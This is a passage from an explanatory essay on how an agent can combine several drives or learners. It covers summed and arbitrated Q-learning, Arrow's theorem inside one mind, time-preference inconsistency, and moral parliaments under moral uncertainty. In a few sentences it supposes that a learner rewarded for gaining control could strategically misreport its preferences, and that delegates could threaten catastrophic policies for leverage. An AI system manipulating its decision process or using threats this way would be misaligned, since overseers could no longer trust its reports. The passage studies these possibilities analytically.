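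One of his arguments against the sum is weaker than it looks, because Q-values already include future rewards. He argues that abandoning a learner also deprives the robot of everything that learner would have contributed later, but the sum already counts those contributions, except for the part lost to discounting. That part can be large in the house robot, where a reward ten steps away counts for 0.6 percent of its value.

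Humphrys also admits that protecting the worst-off learner can go wrong. Suppose one action gives a single learner a loss of 1.0 and the alternative gives three learners a loss of 0.9 each. The smallest-loss rule picks the alternative because its largest individual loss is smaller, even though the total loss is nearly three times as large. He replies that crises seldom coincide, since a situation that is crucial for one learner is usually routine for the others. That depends on the environment, since an animal in a hard winter may be cold, hungry and exposed to predators at once.

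He described the two rules based on totals but never tested them, so the 1996 results can't settle this argument. He recommended trying them in a world where some losses are permanent.

### Learning values under shared control

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later studied an agent that takes the action with the highest sum of its learners' Q-values. They showed that this leads to the best overall policy if each learner estimates its Q-values with a method called Sarsa, but not if each uses Q-learning.

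Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(y, b), where b is the action the agent will actually take next. Q-learning instead uses the best next action for that learner, as if the learner were about to take full control. When several Q-learners share a body, they all make this assumption, but at most one of them can have full control.

Suppose an animal can walk to a fork where it can have either 10 units of food or 10 of water, or to a pond that offers 7 of each. Ignoring discounting, the fork is worth 10 and the pond 14. Q-learning computes each learner's value as if the animal will take that learner's preferred option, so the food and water learners both value the fork at 10. The total is 20, so the animal goes to the fork. Summed Q-learning overrates places where drives conflict, which steers the agent away from compromises. Under Sarsa, the two learners' values for the fork would add up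 to what the animal actually gets.

*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) gives a similar two-step example with two kinds of juice. The true value of going left is 3.5 and that of going right is 4.5, but summed Q-learning estimates both at 5, so the agent chooses at random.

They also show that Sarsa has a different problem when the agent's priorities keep shifting between the juices. The learner for the neglected juice revises its values to fit behaviour that ignores that juice. By the time the juice matters again, the learner has partly forgotten which actions lead to it. This is another way for a drive to lose influence permanently, because its learner becomes less accurate while other drives control the agent.

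Their remedy is soft Q-learning, which penalises the agent for departing from a default way of behaving. They combine the learners' values as

Q = τ ln(w_1 e^(Q_1/τ) + … + w_n e^(Q_n/τ)),

where the weights w add up to 1 and τ sets the strength of the penalty. They rely on an earlier theorem by Todorov, according to which the combined values are exactly right for a reward combined by the same formula. In a simulated four-room building where the important goal changed every 1,000 episodes, soft Q-learning collected more reward than the alternatives they tried and returned to old goals fastest.

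That makes it good at preserving a drive that is temporarily out of use, but less good at protecting a drive from stronger ones in the same decision. As τ shrinks, the formula approaches the highest single Q-value, whatever the weights, so in the three-drive example it would eventually choose Fast. Montero and colleagues' formula for language model rewards leans towards the lowest score instead. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their formula has a different objective from a weighted sum, and that it can fit human choices poorly when people are explicitly trying to maximise such a sum.

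### Four bodily needs

Dulberg and colleagues used summed Q-learning for a simulated animal with four bodily needs. Each need has a level that falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the animal stands near the matching resource. All four levels start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. Since the resources are in different places, staying near one lets the levels of the other three needs fall.

The modular animal has one neural network per need, and the comparison animal has a single larger network. Both have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modular animal's advantage doesn't come from having more of them. Each animal lived for 30,000 steps, and the experimenters varied the initial period of random exploration from 1 step to 10,000. The single network improved with more exploration. With only 1 step of exploration, the modular animal did as well as the best single networks with any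 amount.

The proposed explanation is that each learner benefits from exploration driven by the other needs. When thirst determines where the agent goes, the agent reaches places that the hunger learner would not have led it to, and the hunger learner learns what is there. This benefit comes from having separate learners with different goals. A plain sum gives no drive special protection, and the experiment did not compare it with other ways of combining the four networks.

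However, the two animals also differed in how their rewards combined the needs. Let d be the distance of a need from its target. Each modular learner receives a reward equal to the fall in d². The single network's reward is the fall in

√(d_1⁴ + d_2⁴ + d_3⁴ + d_4⁴).

Squaring protects neglected needs by giving a need more influence as it gets worse. Reducing a shortfall from 4 to 3 earns 7 points, while reducing one from 1 to 0 earns 1. Under the single network's formula, a severe need also nearly eliminates the reward for fixing a mild one. If one need is 4 away from its target, another is 1 away, and the other two are satisfied, fixing the mild need earns about 0.03.

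This matters for the test in which the experimenters froze one need and only the modular animal kept the others steady. They froze it at 20, 15 above its target. By the formula, correcting another need's shortfall of 1 would then have earned the single network about 0.002, compared with 1 for the modular learner, because the frozen need dominated the single network's reward. At least some of the modular animal's robustness may therefore come from keeping the rewards separate, regardless of what the networks had learned.

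The fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without prompting, coped better when the environment changed, and kept their needs in better balance as the number of needs grew. Its supporting analysis attributes the last two advantages to exploration and more efficient representation, and so to separate learning. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes these subagents as competing when the agent selects an action. They compete only in that the agent adds their values together, and a need with large enough values could still dominate the sum.

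### Learners with incompatible rewards

Dulberg's team could give every need the same reward formula, but programmers who combine learners written by different people can't assume the formulas will match. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this problem in a small grid where a simulated rabbit has to find food and avoid a wolf. The food learner gets 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf learner gets −1 when the rabbit is caught and 0.1 for every step the rabbit survives. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, a rabbit that summed the two learners' Sarsa values settled at a lower score than before.

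Their alternative, Arbi-Q, adds an arbitrator that learns which of the two learners to follow in each situation. The arbitrator has its own reward, which measures how well the rabbit is doing overall, and it does not use the learners' Q-values, so multiplying the wolf learner's rewards did not change the result. The design closely resembles the learned switch in the house robot and has the same drawback: someone must write the overall reward, and a drive gets only as much protection as that reward gives it. Simpkins and Isbell accept this kind of "benevolent dictator" because an impossibility theorem rules out an ideal vote among the learners.

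Like W-learning, Arbi-Q can only take actions that come from one of the learners, so it would never find Careful. According to Simpkins and Isbell, negotiated W-learning has done worse than summed Sarsa values on problems like the rabbit's. This counts against Humphrys's expectation that rules based on totals would disappoint. But his argument centred on unrecoverable losses, and the test has none, because a rabbit caught by the wolf reappears elsewhere.

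*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. Its arbitrator gives each learner a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted total. This method can compensate for mismatched rewards and still choose an action that no learner ranks first. With badly mismatched rewards, it beat both the plain sum and Arbi-Q in the rabbit's world, a racing task and the video game Qbert. Arbi-Q did poorly with the rabbit because the predator is nearly always close, so the rabbit gets killed if it follows the food learner and goes without food if it follows the predator learner.

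In Qbert the plain sum failed even when the rewards were comparable. Gupta and colleagues suspect it failed because a plain sum gives each learner the same importance in every situation. A standard single network eventually did about as well as their method in all three tasks, so the main gain from separate learners was faster learning.

Their arbitrator can give a learner a weight of zero in every situation. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (Jang and Kim, 2025) prevents this by keeping every learner's influence between a lower and an upper bound. Its agent combines five Q-learning networks and, within those bounds, gives more weight to the ones with smaller recent prediction errors. In 26 Atari games whose objectives changed during play, the agent came first more often than any of the three others tested, with a win rate of 50.5 percent.

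They then replaced the weighting with a random choice of network, and the agent did about as well. Most of the gain seems to have come from how they trained the networks, with each learning mainly from experience that suited it. But all five networks have the same goal, so choosing one at random doesn't sacrifice any other goal. The choice of rule would probably matter more if the networks served different needs, such as hunger and thirst.

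## Arrow's theorem applied to a single mind

Simpkins and Isbell put a "benevolent dictator" in charge of their rabbit because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The theorem concerns rules that combine several rankings of the same options into one. Arrow had voters and public policies in mind, but the mathematics is the same if the voters are drives and the options are actions one agent could take.

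### The conditions and the conclusion

Each drive ranks the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The rule receives only these rankings, not scores. The table restates the five conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) in terms of drives.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings the drives could have |
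| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties but never circular |
| Weak Pareto | If every drive strictly prefers x to y, so does the agent |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If no drive changes its ranking of x against y, neither does the agent |
| Non-dictatorship | No drive gets its way on every pair of options whatever the others prefer |

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of drives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Any rule that satisfies the first four therefore has a dictator, a drive whose strict preferences the agent always shares. The other drives can affect how the agent ranks two options only when the dictator is indifferent between them.

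Majority voting on one pair of options at a time fails only the social ordering condition. Suppose an animal's drives rank three options like this:

| Drive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Forage | Sleep | Hide |
| Fatigue | Sleep | Hide | Forage |
| Fear | Hide | Forage | Sleep |

Forage beats Sleep by two votes to one, Sleep beats Hide, and Hide beats Forage. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The animal has no best option, and its choice depends on whatever sets the order of the comparisons, such as which stimulus it notices first. If it compares foraging with sleeping and then the winner with hiding, it hides. If it leaves sleeping until last, it sleeps.

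### How influence collapses into one drive

In the proof, a group of drives is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the agent prefers x to y whenever all the group's members do, whatever the other drives prefer.

A group of drives that can impose its preference on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Suppose the agent prefers Forage to Sleep whenever everyone in the group does, even if all the other drives disagree. Let the group's members rank Forage first, Sleep second and Hide third, and let every other drive rank Sleep first. The agent prefers Forage to Sleep because the group does, and Sleep to Hide because all the drives do. It must then prefer Forage to Hide, or its ranking would be circular. The drives outside the group could have ranked Forage and Hide either way, and by independence the position of Sleep cannot affect how the agent ranks those two. So the group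 can also impose its preference for Forage over Hide. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

Decisive groups also shrink. Split a decisive group into two parts, G and H. Give G hunger's ranking from the table, H fatigue's ranking, and every drive outside the group fear's ranking. G and H both prefer Sleep to Hide, so the agent does too. There are now two possibilities:

- The agent prefers Forage to Hide. Only G has that preference, so G has prevailed against all the other drives on one pair. Its power spreads, and G is decisive.
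- The agent ranks Hide at least as high as Forage. Since it prefers Sleep to Hide, it must prefer Sleep to Forage. Only H has that preference, so H is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The weak Pareto condition makes the group of all drives decisive, and repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive drive. Unrestricted domain allows the proof to use any rankings.

### Cycles in one person

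In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) looked for majority cycles in individuals' preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was more intelligent and richer than Y, Y was more intelligent and better looking than Z, and Z was better looking and richer than X. The students could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, as if they had decided each pair by majority rule over intelligence, looks and wealth.

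If the students had tossed a coin for each pair, about 16 would have produced a cycle, with half the cycles running in each direction. All the cycles May found ran in the direction that majority voting predicts, which is hard to explain by chance. He argued that conflicting criteria can be expected to produce cycles, and that utility theory therefore fails in many economic situations because it requires transitive preferences.

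Later evidence is less favourable to him. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of thirteen, then repeat the task two months later. Nearly all produced some cycles, but more than 90 percent of the cycles from the first round did not recur in the second, so most were probably careless errors. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals is still lacking. Wang, He and He returned to romantic partners in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, using repeated choices between pairs. Their four models with transitive preferences explained the choices better than four that allowed cycles.

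Even in May's study, 45 students had no cycle. People may sometimes count criteria when a test is designed to make them do so, but they don't seem to choose this way usually. If their preferences are mostly transitive, Arrow's theorem implies that one of its other conditions fails. For example, one criterion may override the rest, or people may weigh how much better one partner is than another.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (1986). The title refers to Faust's complaint that two souls live in his breast. Voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking even with only two souls. Suppose one ranks a feast first, a nap second and study third, while the other ranks study first, the feast second and the nap third. Votes between the nap and study and between study and the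 feast are both ties. A consistent ranking would then have to make the nap and the feast equal too, but both souls prefer the feast.

According to *Faustian Agents* (Vienneau, 2010), Krause later called the method by which such a person chooses among conflicting rankings "character". Two people with identical souls could then act differently because they differ in character. Vienneau replaces the single ranking with a list of the best choices for each menu of options. This works for a small example, but a person facing many menus needs a general method. Pairwise voting is a poor one because the result depends on the order of the votes.

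### Learners that different programmers wrote

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*. In partial programming, a programmer writes some of an agent's behaviour and leaves the rest for it to learn. Bhat and colleagues argued that the learning modules of a realistic program have different and possibly conflicting goals, but that many existing methods for combining them assume a shared goal and comparable scores.

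Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, lists five conditions an ideal arbitrator should meet. Four correspond to Arrow's and require the arbitrator to handle any set of modules, respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant actions and have no dictator. The fifth is scale invariance: rescaling one module's Q-values should not change the chosen action. This would let programmers swap modules without adjusting their rewards. According to Simpkins, no arbitrator meets all five conditions when there are three or more actions.

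That conclusion depends on what counts as rescaling. If every Q-value is positive and modules differ only by a multiplier, the arbitrator can multiply the modules' Q-values and pick the action with the highest product. This rule meets all five conditions, but it fails if modules also differ by an added constant, as separately written modules often do.

Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as scheduling. The arbitrator allocates control among the modules instead of merging their preferences, and the programmer states the trade-offs between subproblems explicitly. The modules' scores then need no common unit. Simpkins describes the arbitrator as a special module that acts as a benevolent dictator, so the design violates Arrow's non-dictatorship condition. Bhat and colleagues did not specify an arbitration algorithm, and Arbi-Q later attempted to provide one.

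A dictator that is not one of the drives is less worrying than hunger or fear as dictator. A scheduler can also let a drive that loses now have a turn later, which Arrow's theorem does not cover when the options are single actions. But if the drives ranked whole schedules and the agent had to combine those rankings, the theorem would apply again.

### Which conditions survive inside one mind

Transitivity is harder to give up for one mind than for a society. The economist James Buchanan's 1954 objection that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups has little force when the drives belong to one individual, who has to act on the result. A milder step is to keep strict preferences transitive but let ties be intransitive, as in Faust's case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions hold, this leads to an oligarchy. The agent prefers x to y if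 all members of a particular group do, and each member can block any preference that goes against its own. If the group contains every drive, each has a veto, but the agent will often have no preference.

Of Arrow's conditions, independence is the hardest to justify when the voters are parts of one mind. Arrow defended it partly on the ground that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, but a robot's designer can read each learner's Q-value for every action. Others defend it because rules that violate it encourage strategic voting. One example is the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Borda election in which option B beats option A by 11 points to 10. A voter who ranks A first and B second can reverse the result by pretending to rank B last. Thirst can't misreport its preferences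 this way, nor can a learner that only predicts its own rewards, but a learner that was rewarded in training for gaining control might.

The Borda count is also safer when the options are fixed, as the house robot's nine moves are. In the three-drive example, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, Fast wins with 4 points to Halt's 3 and Careful's 2. If we add two more ways of halting, and every drive ranks each one just below the last, a first place is worth 4 points and Halt beats Fast by 9 points to 8. Whoever draws up the list of options could therefore decide the outcome without changing any drive.

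Unrestricted domain is harder to judge. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral value, unlike a voter, always ranks a given set of options the same way, so a rule for combining values need not handle every possible ranking. This is more convincing for moral values than for hunger, which ranks foraging and sleeping differently before and after a meal. It is also unconvincing for Bhat and colleagues' modules, because programmers may replace them. In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, Binder (2019) gives a similar reason for keeping the condition when the parts are a person's identities, namely that the procedure should work for different people. Binder also shows that majority rule gives a transitive preference if a person's values overlap in a certain way.

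The best-known restriction requires all the options to lie on a line, with each drive liking them less the further they are from its favourite. If three voters share a pot of porridge, and one wants it hot, one warm and one cold, majority voting picks warm. With an odd number of voters, it always picks the middle voter's favourite. The three-drive example doesn't fit this pattern however the options are arranged, because each option is some drive's last choice. Where the pattern holds, majority voting protects drives in the middle and may permanently override an extreme one.

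That leaves the scores, which may be readable inside a machine, but reading them isn't enough. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility persists when the rule can use the strength of each voter's preferences but cannot compare strengths between voters. If one learner has a Q-value of 9 and another has 8, those numbers don't show which has the stronger preference, so the scale problem returns.

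Grades such as "good" and "poor" carry less information than comparable scores, but choosing the option with the highest median grade meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. Each grade must still mean the same thing for every drive. Treating the scores in the three-drive example as grades gives medians of 9 for Fast, 8 for Halt and 7 for Careful, so the robot works fast.

*The impossibility of rational consumer choice* finds an Arrow-like paradox for shoppers who compare goods with incommensurable aspects, and suggests a solution in the spirit of Herbert Simon and Amos Tversky. Simon proposed that people look for an option that is good enough. If every drive in the example requires a score of at least 5, only Careful passes. Each drive could have its own threshold on its own scale, but someone has to set the thresholds, and sometimes no option will pass.

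The next table compares the escapes in the three-drive example, with equal weights.

| What gives way | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings as the only input | Highest sum of comparable scores | Careful |
| Independence | Borda count | Fast |
| Transitivity of ties | A veto for every drive | All three options tie |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting | Fast |
| Determinism | A randomly chosen drive decides | Fast two times in three, otherwise Halt |
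| Non-dictatorship | One drive always decides | That drive's favourite |

Of these rules, only the sum picks Careful. The drives rank Careful second, third and second, so it looks like a poor option from the rankings alone, and only the scores show that it is a compromise. The table also shows that non-dictatorship does little to protect a minority drive. Neither the Borda count nor majority voting has a dictator, yet under both rules the robot would work fast however Avoid damage ranked the options.

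### Drives with different time preferences

Comparable scores do not remove every obstacle. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Play loses half its value for each day of delay, while work loses only a tenth. The agent adds up the two objectives' values for each plan:

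| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans. In Ainslie's account, a single hyperbolic discount curve causes this kind of reversal. Here each objective has an exponential discount curve, which would never reverse a preference by itself, and the inconsistency comes from adding the objectives together.

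Pitis proves that the problem is general, assuming that each objective, and the agent as a whole, is consistent over time and follows the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. Pitis also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two plans whenever all its objectives are. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's values must then be a weighted sum of its objectives' values, with fixed weights. If play is indifferent between two plans and work is not, only work affects the agent's preference, so the agent must discount the future at work's rate. By the same argument with the roles reversed, it must also discount at play's rate, so the two rates must be equal.

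The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, which requires storing one extra number per objective. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reward for playing is now "non-Markovian", because it depends on how many days have passed as well as on what the agent does that day.

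Because of this consistency, the agent plays once and never again. The weight of play relative to work falls by four ninths every day and is below 0.3 percent of its original level after ten days. Pitis recognises a broader form of this problem, a "first-period dictatorship" in which the preferences of the first moment govern all later ones. One of the paper's remedies, historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back towards the current preferences at each step. In a numerical example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, at most once every ten steps. When the agent keeps 90 percent of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. On the first day, the agent values this plan at 3.105, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

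If the agent's preferences never change, though, it still plays only once under historical discounting with a high enough retention rate. Under Pitis's other remedy, the agent follows its plan for a fixed number of steps and then resets the weights to their original values, so it plays again after every reset.

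## A parliament of moral theories

Arrow's theorem leaves out deals, in which one drive concedes a question that matters little to it in return for getting its way on another. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a rule based on such deals for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Under his rule, a person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

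Bostrom gives the example of someone with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. This person would act mostly in their own interest but might give part of their income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates would get that concession by giving up influence on questions they care less about.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea and compared it with three simpler rules.

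### Kira's dinner

Kira is choosing between three meals and has some credence in four moral theories.

| Theory | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only humans count | 40% | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count, clams don't | 30% | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong |
| Animal Welfare: all animals count | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted |
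| No Pork: eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |

The three welfare theories are forms of utilitarianism that permit only the best option. Kira would benefit most from the pork pie and least from the curry, so the curry is slightly wrong even under Vertebrate Welfare.

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie, which she thinks is 60 percent likely to be wrong. The result also depends on how she counts theories. Someone with 10 percent credence in egoism and 90 percent in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten versions of it, would have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 percent.

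Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids the counting problem. The linguine has a 50 percent chance of being permissible, the pork pie 40 percent and the curry 30 percent, so Kira orders the linguine. But under this rule, choosing a slightly disappointing dinner is as wrong as slaughtering an animal that matters morally.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. It is the weighted sum again, with Kira's credences as the weights. Suppose she would enjoy the linguine 1 point less than the pie, and the curry 2 points less. Suppose also that any harm to an animal that counts morally, or any breach of the pork rule, is a loss of 100 points, and that enjoyment doesn't count under No Pork. The expected loss is 60 for the pie, 10.8 for the linguine and 1.6 for the curry, so she orders the curry. The curry remains the best choice as long as the harm to clams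 is above 8 points under Animal Welfare. This rule's weakness is the scale problem, because there is no accepted way to compare breaking an absolute prohibition with losing a little pleasure.

The theories have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates in the parliament. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry too, since no delegate would strongly object. Whether they are right depends on how the delegates vote.

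### Bargaining before a lottery

Under majority voting, if one theory has 51 of 100 delegates, those delegates never need to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes on different questions, propose new options or agree on a compromise.

In Bostrom's example, egoism gives 100 points to keeping all of one's income and 0 to giving it all away, and utilitarianism does the reverse. If each side votes for its favourite, there is a 10 percent chance that everything goes to charity. This lottery is worth 90 points to the egoist delegates and 10 to the utilitarians. A proposal to give away 15 percent is worth 15 points to the utilitarians and 95 to the egoists, because the last part of an income matters least. Both sides do better than under the lottery,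 so all 100 delegates can vote for it. Averaging the scores by credence would instead favour keeping everything, by 90 points to 87.

The egoists bargain because even a few hostile votes give their worst outcome a real chance. They will concede more to a larger minority, giving up as much as 10 points to win over ten delegates but no more than 1 point to win over a single delegate.

Bargaining distinguishes the parliament from random dictatorship, which picks one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and does whatever that theory ranks first. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that random dictatorship can never choose a compromise option. Suppose two theories each give 100 to their own favourite, 0 to the other's and 99 to a third option. Random dictatorship would never choose the third. In a parliament with equal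 numbers of delegates for each theory, the lottery would have an expected value of 50 for each side, so the delegates would quickly agree on the option worth 99 to both.

Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises than maximising expected choiceworthiness is, because the latter tends to select extreme options. This is true of the egoist's donation, but not of every compromise. Suppose two equally credible theories score one option 10 and 1, another 1 and 10, and a compromise 5 and 5. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would never select the compromise, however the theories were weighted. Delegates who care only about expected value would also reject it, because an even lottery between the other two options is worth 5.5 to each side. To choose the compromise, the parliament would need delegates who dislike risk, or a different voting rule.

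In both Bostrom's proposal and Newberry and Ord's, the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

A rule is fanatical if it lets a theory with very little credence control the decision because that theory assigns it enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two burning rooms. In the right-hand room it can see one collapsed person. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are still inside. Utilitarianism favours the left-hand room, where the robot would save two people on average. The robot's version of deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, requires it to save the person it can see.

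| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. With these scores, it would choose the right room at any credence in deontology above about 0.011 percent.

Szabo and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the highest credence-weighted median score is never fanatical. In this example, though, the median is the utilitarian score, so the rule overrides deontology completely. Their other proposal, a mean that leaves out some of the most extreme scores, is less resistant to fanaticism.

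In a parliament of 100, deontology has one delegate, whatever scores it assigns. Multiplying those scores by a thousand would not give it a second vote, and if the parliament voted only on the two rooms, deontology would lose. If the parliament were deciding several questions together, the delegate could concentrate its influence on the rooms, but it would then have less influence on the other questions.

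Fanaticism may not always be a fault. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because about 10^19 are alive at any time. This looks like a mistake. But they think that someone almost certain that only consequences matter might be right to hesitate before killing one person for a somewhat greater good, and this hesitation also gives a lot of influence to a theory with little credence. Any rule that blocks fanaticism may have another flaw. Newberry and Ord cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that a decision rule that isn't reckless about tiny probabilities must either be excessively timid about them or make intransitive choices.

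### The doomsday button

If the lottery is actually run, a theory with tiny credence doesn't need high stakes to cause a disaster, because repeated draws will eventually select it. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent that can press a "doomsday button", which might, for example, shut down the internet forever. Pressing it scores −1,000 and −10,000 under two theories that together hold 99.9 percent of the credence, and +100 under a third that holds 0.1 percent.

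If the agent draws a random dictator at every step, the chance that it has pressed the button passes 50 percent after 693 steps and 99 percent after 4,603. Drawing once, before the agent starts work, would seem to limit the risk to 0.1 percent. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice, because many teams may deploy agents, each with its own draw, and an agent would need a new draw every time its credences were revised.

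Bargaining doesn't remove the danger either. In the example, the third theory gives every option except the button a score of zero, so the other delegates have nothing to offer it on this question and would have to win its vote with a concession on another. The final plurality vote reliably protects them, because the button gets 0.1 percent of the vote and loses.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a milder case in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025). A person has 10 percent credence in a theory that requires them to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90 percent credence in one that forbids it. No deal is possible, so a real lottery would give a 10 percent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

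### Keeping the delegates ignorant

The delegates therefore have to believe that a lottery will decide the vote, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. If they knew this, the egoist majority would have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but say that imaginary delegates can be assumed to remain unaware of it.

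This seems a legitimate way to define a rule, because nobody is deceived when Kira works out what delegates would agree to if a lottery were coming and then acts on that agreement. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar step in their own theory and defend it by arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite plan, which a lottery doesn't do.

But delegates who prepare for the wrong voting rule can vote badly. At Kira's dinner, the curry is the worst meal by Human Welfare's standards, so its 40 delegates would rather face the lottery than agree to the curry, unless someone offers them votes on another question. Suppose nobody does, and the No Pork delegates join Animal Welfare in voting for the curry. The pie then gets 40 votes, and the linguine and the curry get 30 each. Splitting their votes wouldn't hurt the opponents of pork in a lottery, where the pie's chance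 is 40 percent either way, but a plurality vote actually decides the meal, so Kira eats the pie.

The delegates' ignorance can also harm a minority. In the three-drive example, suppose the drive to finish the task has 50 delegates, the drive to save effort has 30 and the drive to avoid damage has 20. Without a deal, Fast gets 80 votes and Halt gets 20. Now suppose all the damage delegates and some of the finish delegates agree to vote for Careful. The table shows what each drive's delegates expect if they believe in the lottery.

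| Finish delegates who switch | Value to finish the task | Value to avoid damage | Winner of the real vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 8.0 | 1.8 | Fast, 80 to 20 |
| 25 | 8.65 | 3.6 | Fast, 55 to 45 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 4.8 | Careful, 60 to 40 |

Either deal looks good to both drives. If 25 delegates switch, however, the 45 percent chance of Careful that the damage delegates bargained for doesn't exist, and the robot works fast. Whether the parliament protects this minority drive therefore depends on how hard the delegates bargain.

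Besides ignorance, the theory must stipulate limits on how delegates negotiate. A comment in the online discussion *polymath style attack on the parliamentary model for moral* points out that they must not negotiate quite like real agents, who might threaten to adopt a terrible policy to gain leverage. A delegate who threatened to vote for pressing the doomsday button could extract concessions even if its theory did not favor pressing it.

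### One vote or many

Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as a major theoretical defect of their proposal. When the parliament votes on each pair of options separately, three theories with equal credence can produce the same majority cycle as hunger, fatigue and fear. Deciding everything in one vote would avoid the cycle, but the delegates would have to consider every choice the person might ever face.

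Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example to show how voting on decisions separately can be a disadvantage. Jenny, a hypothetical person, must decide whether to kill one person or let two die. She must also decide whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Plan | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
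|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate choices, the theories disagree on each and there is nothing to trade. Tossing a coin for each choice gives both theories an average of 0. If she considers the four plans together, she can follow each theory on the choice where it has more at stake, and both get 9.

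Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament, for instance when the moral stakes are significant and the options fairly clear. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more definite test, which counts every plan the person can decide on now as an option. Jenny can easily compare four plans, so she should consider them together. The test handles her case well, but it doesn't allow for trades with choices she doesn't yet foresee.

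### Bargains without a parliament

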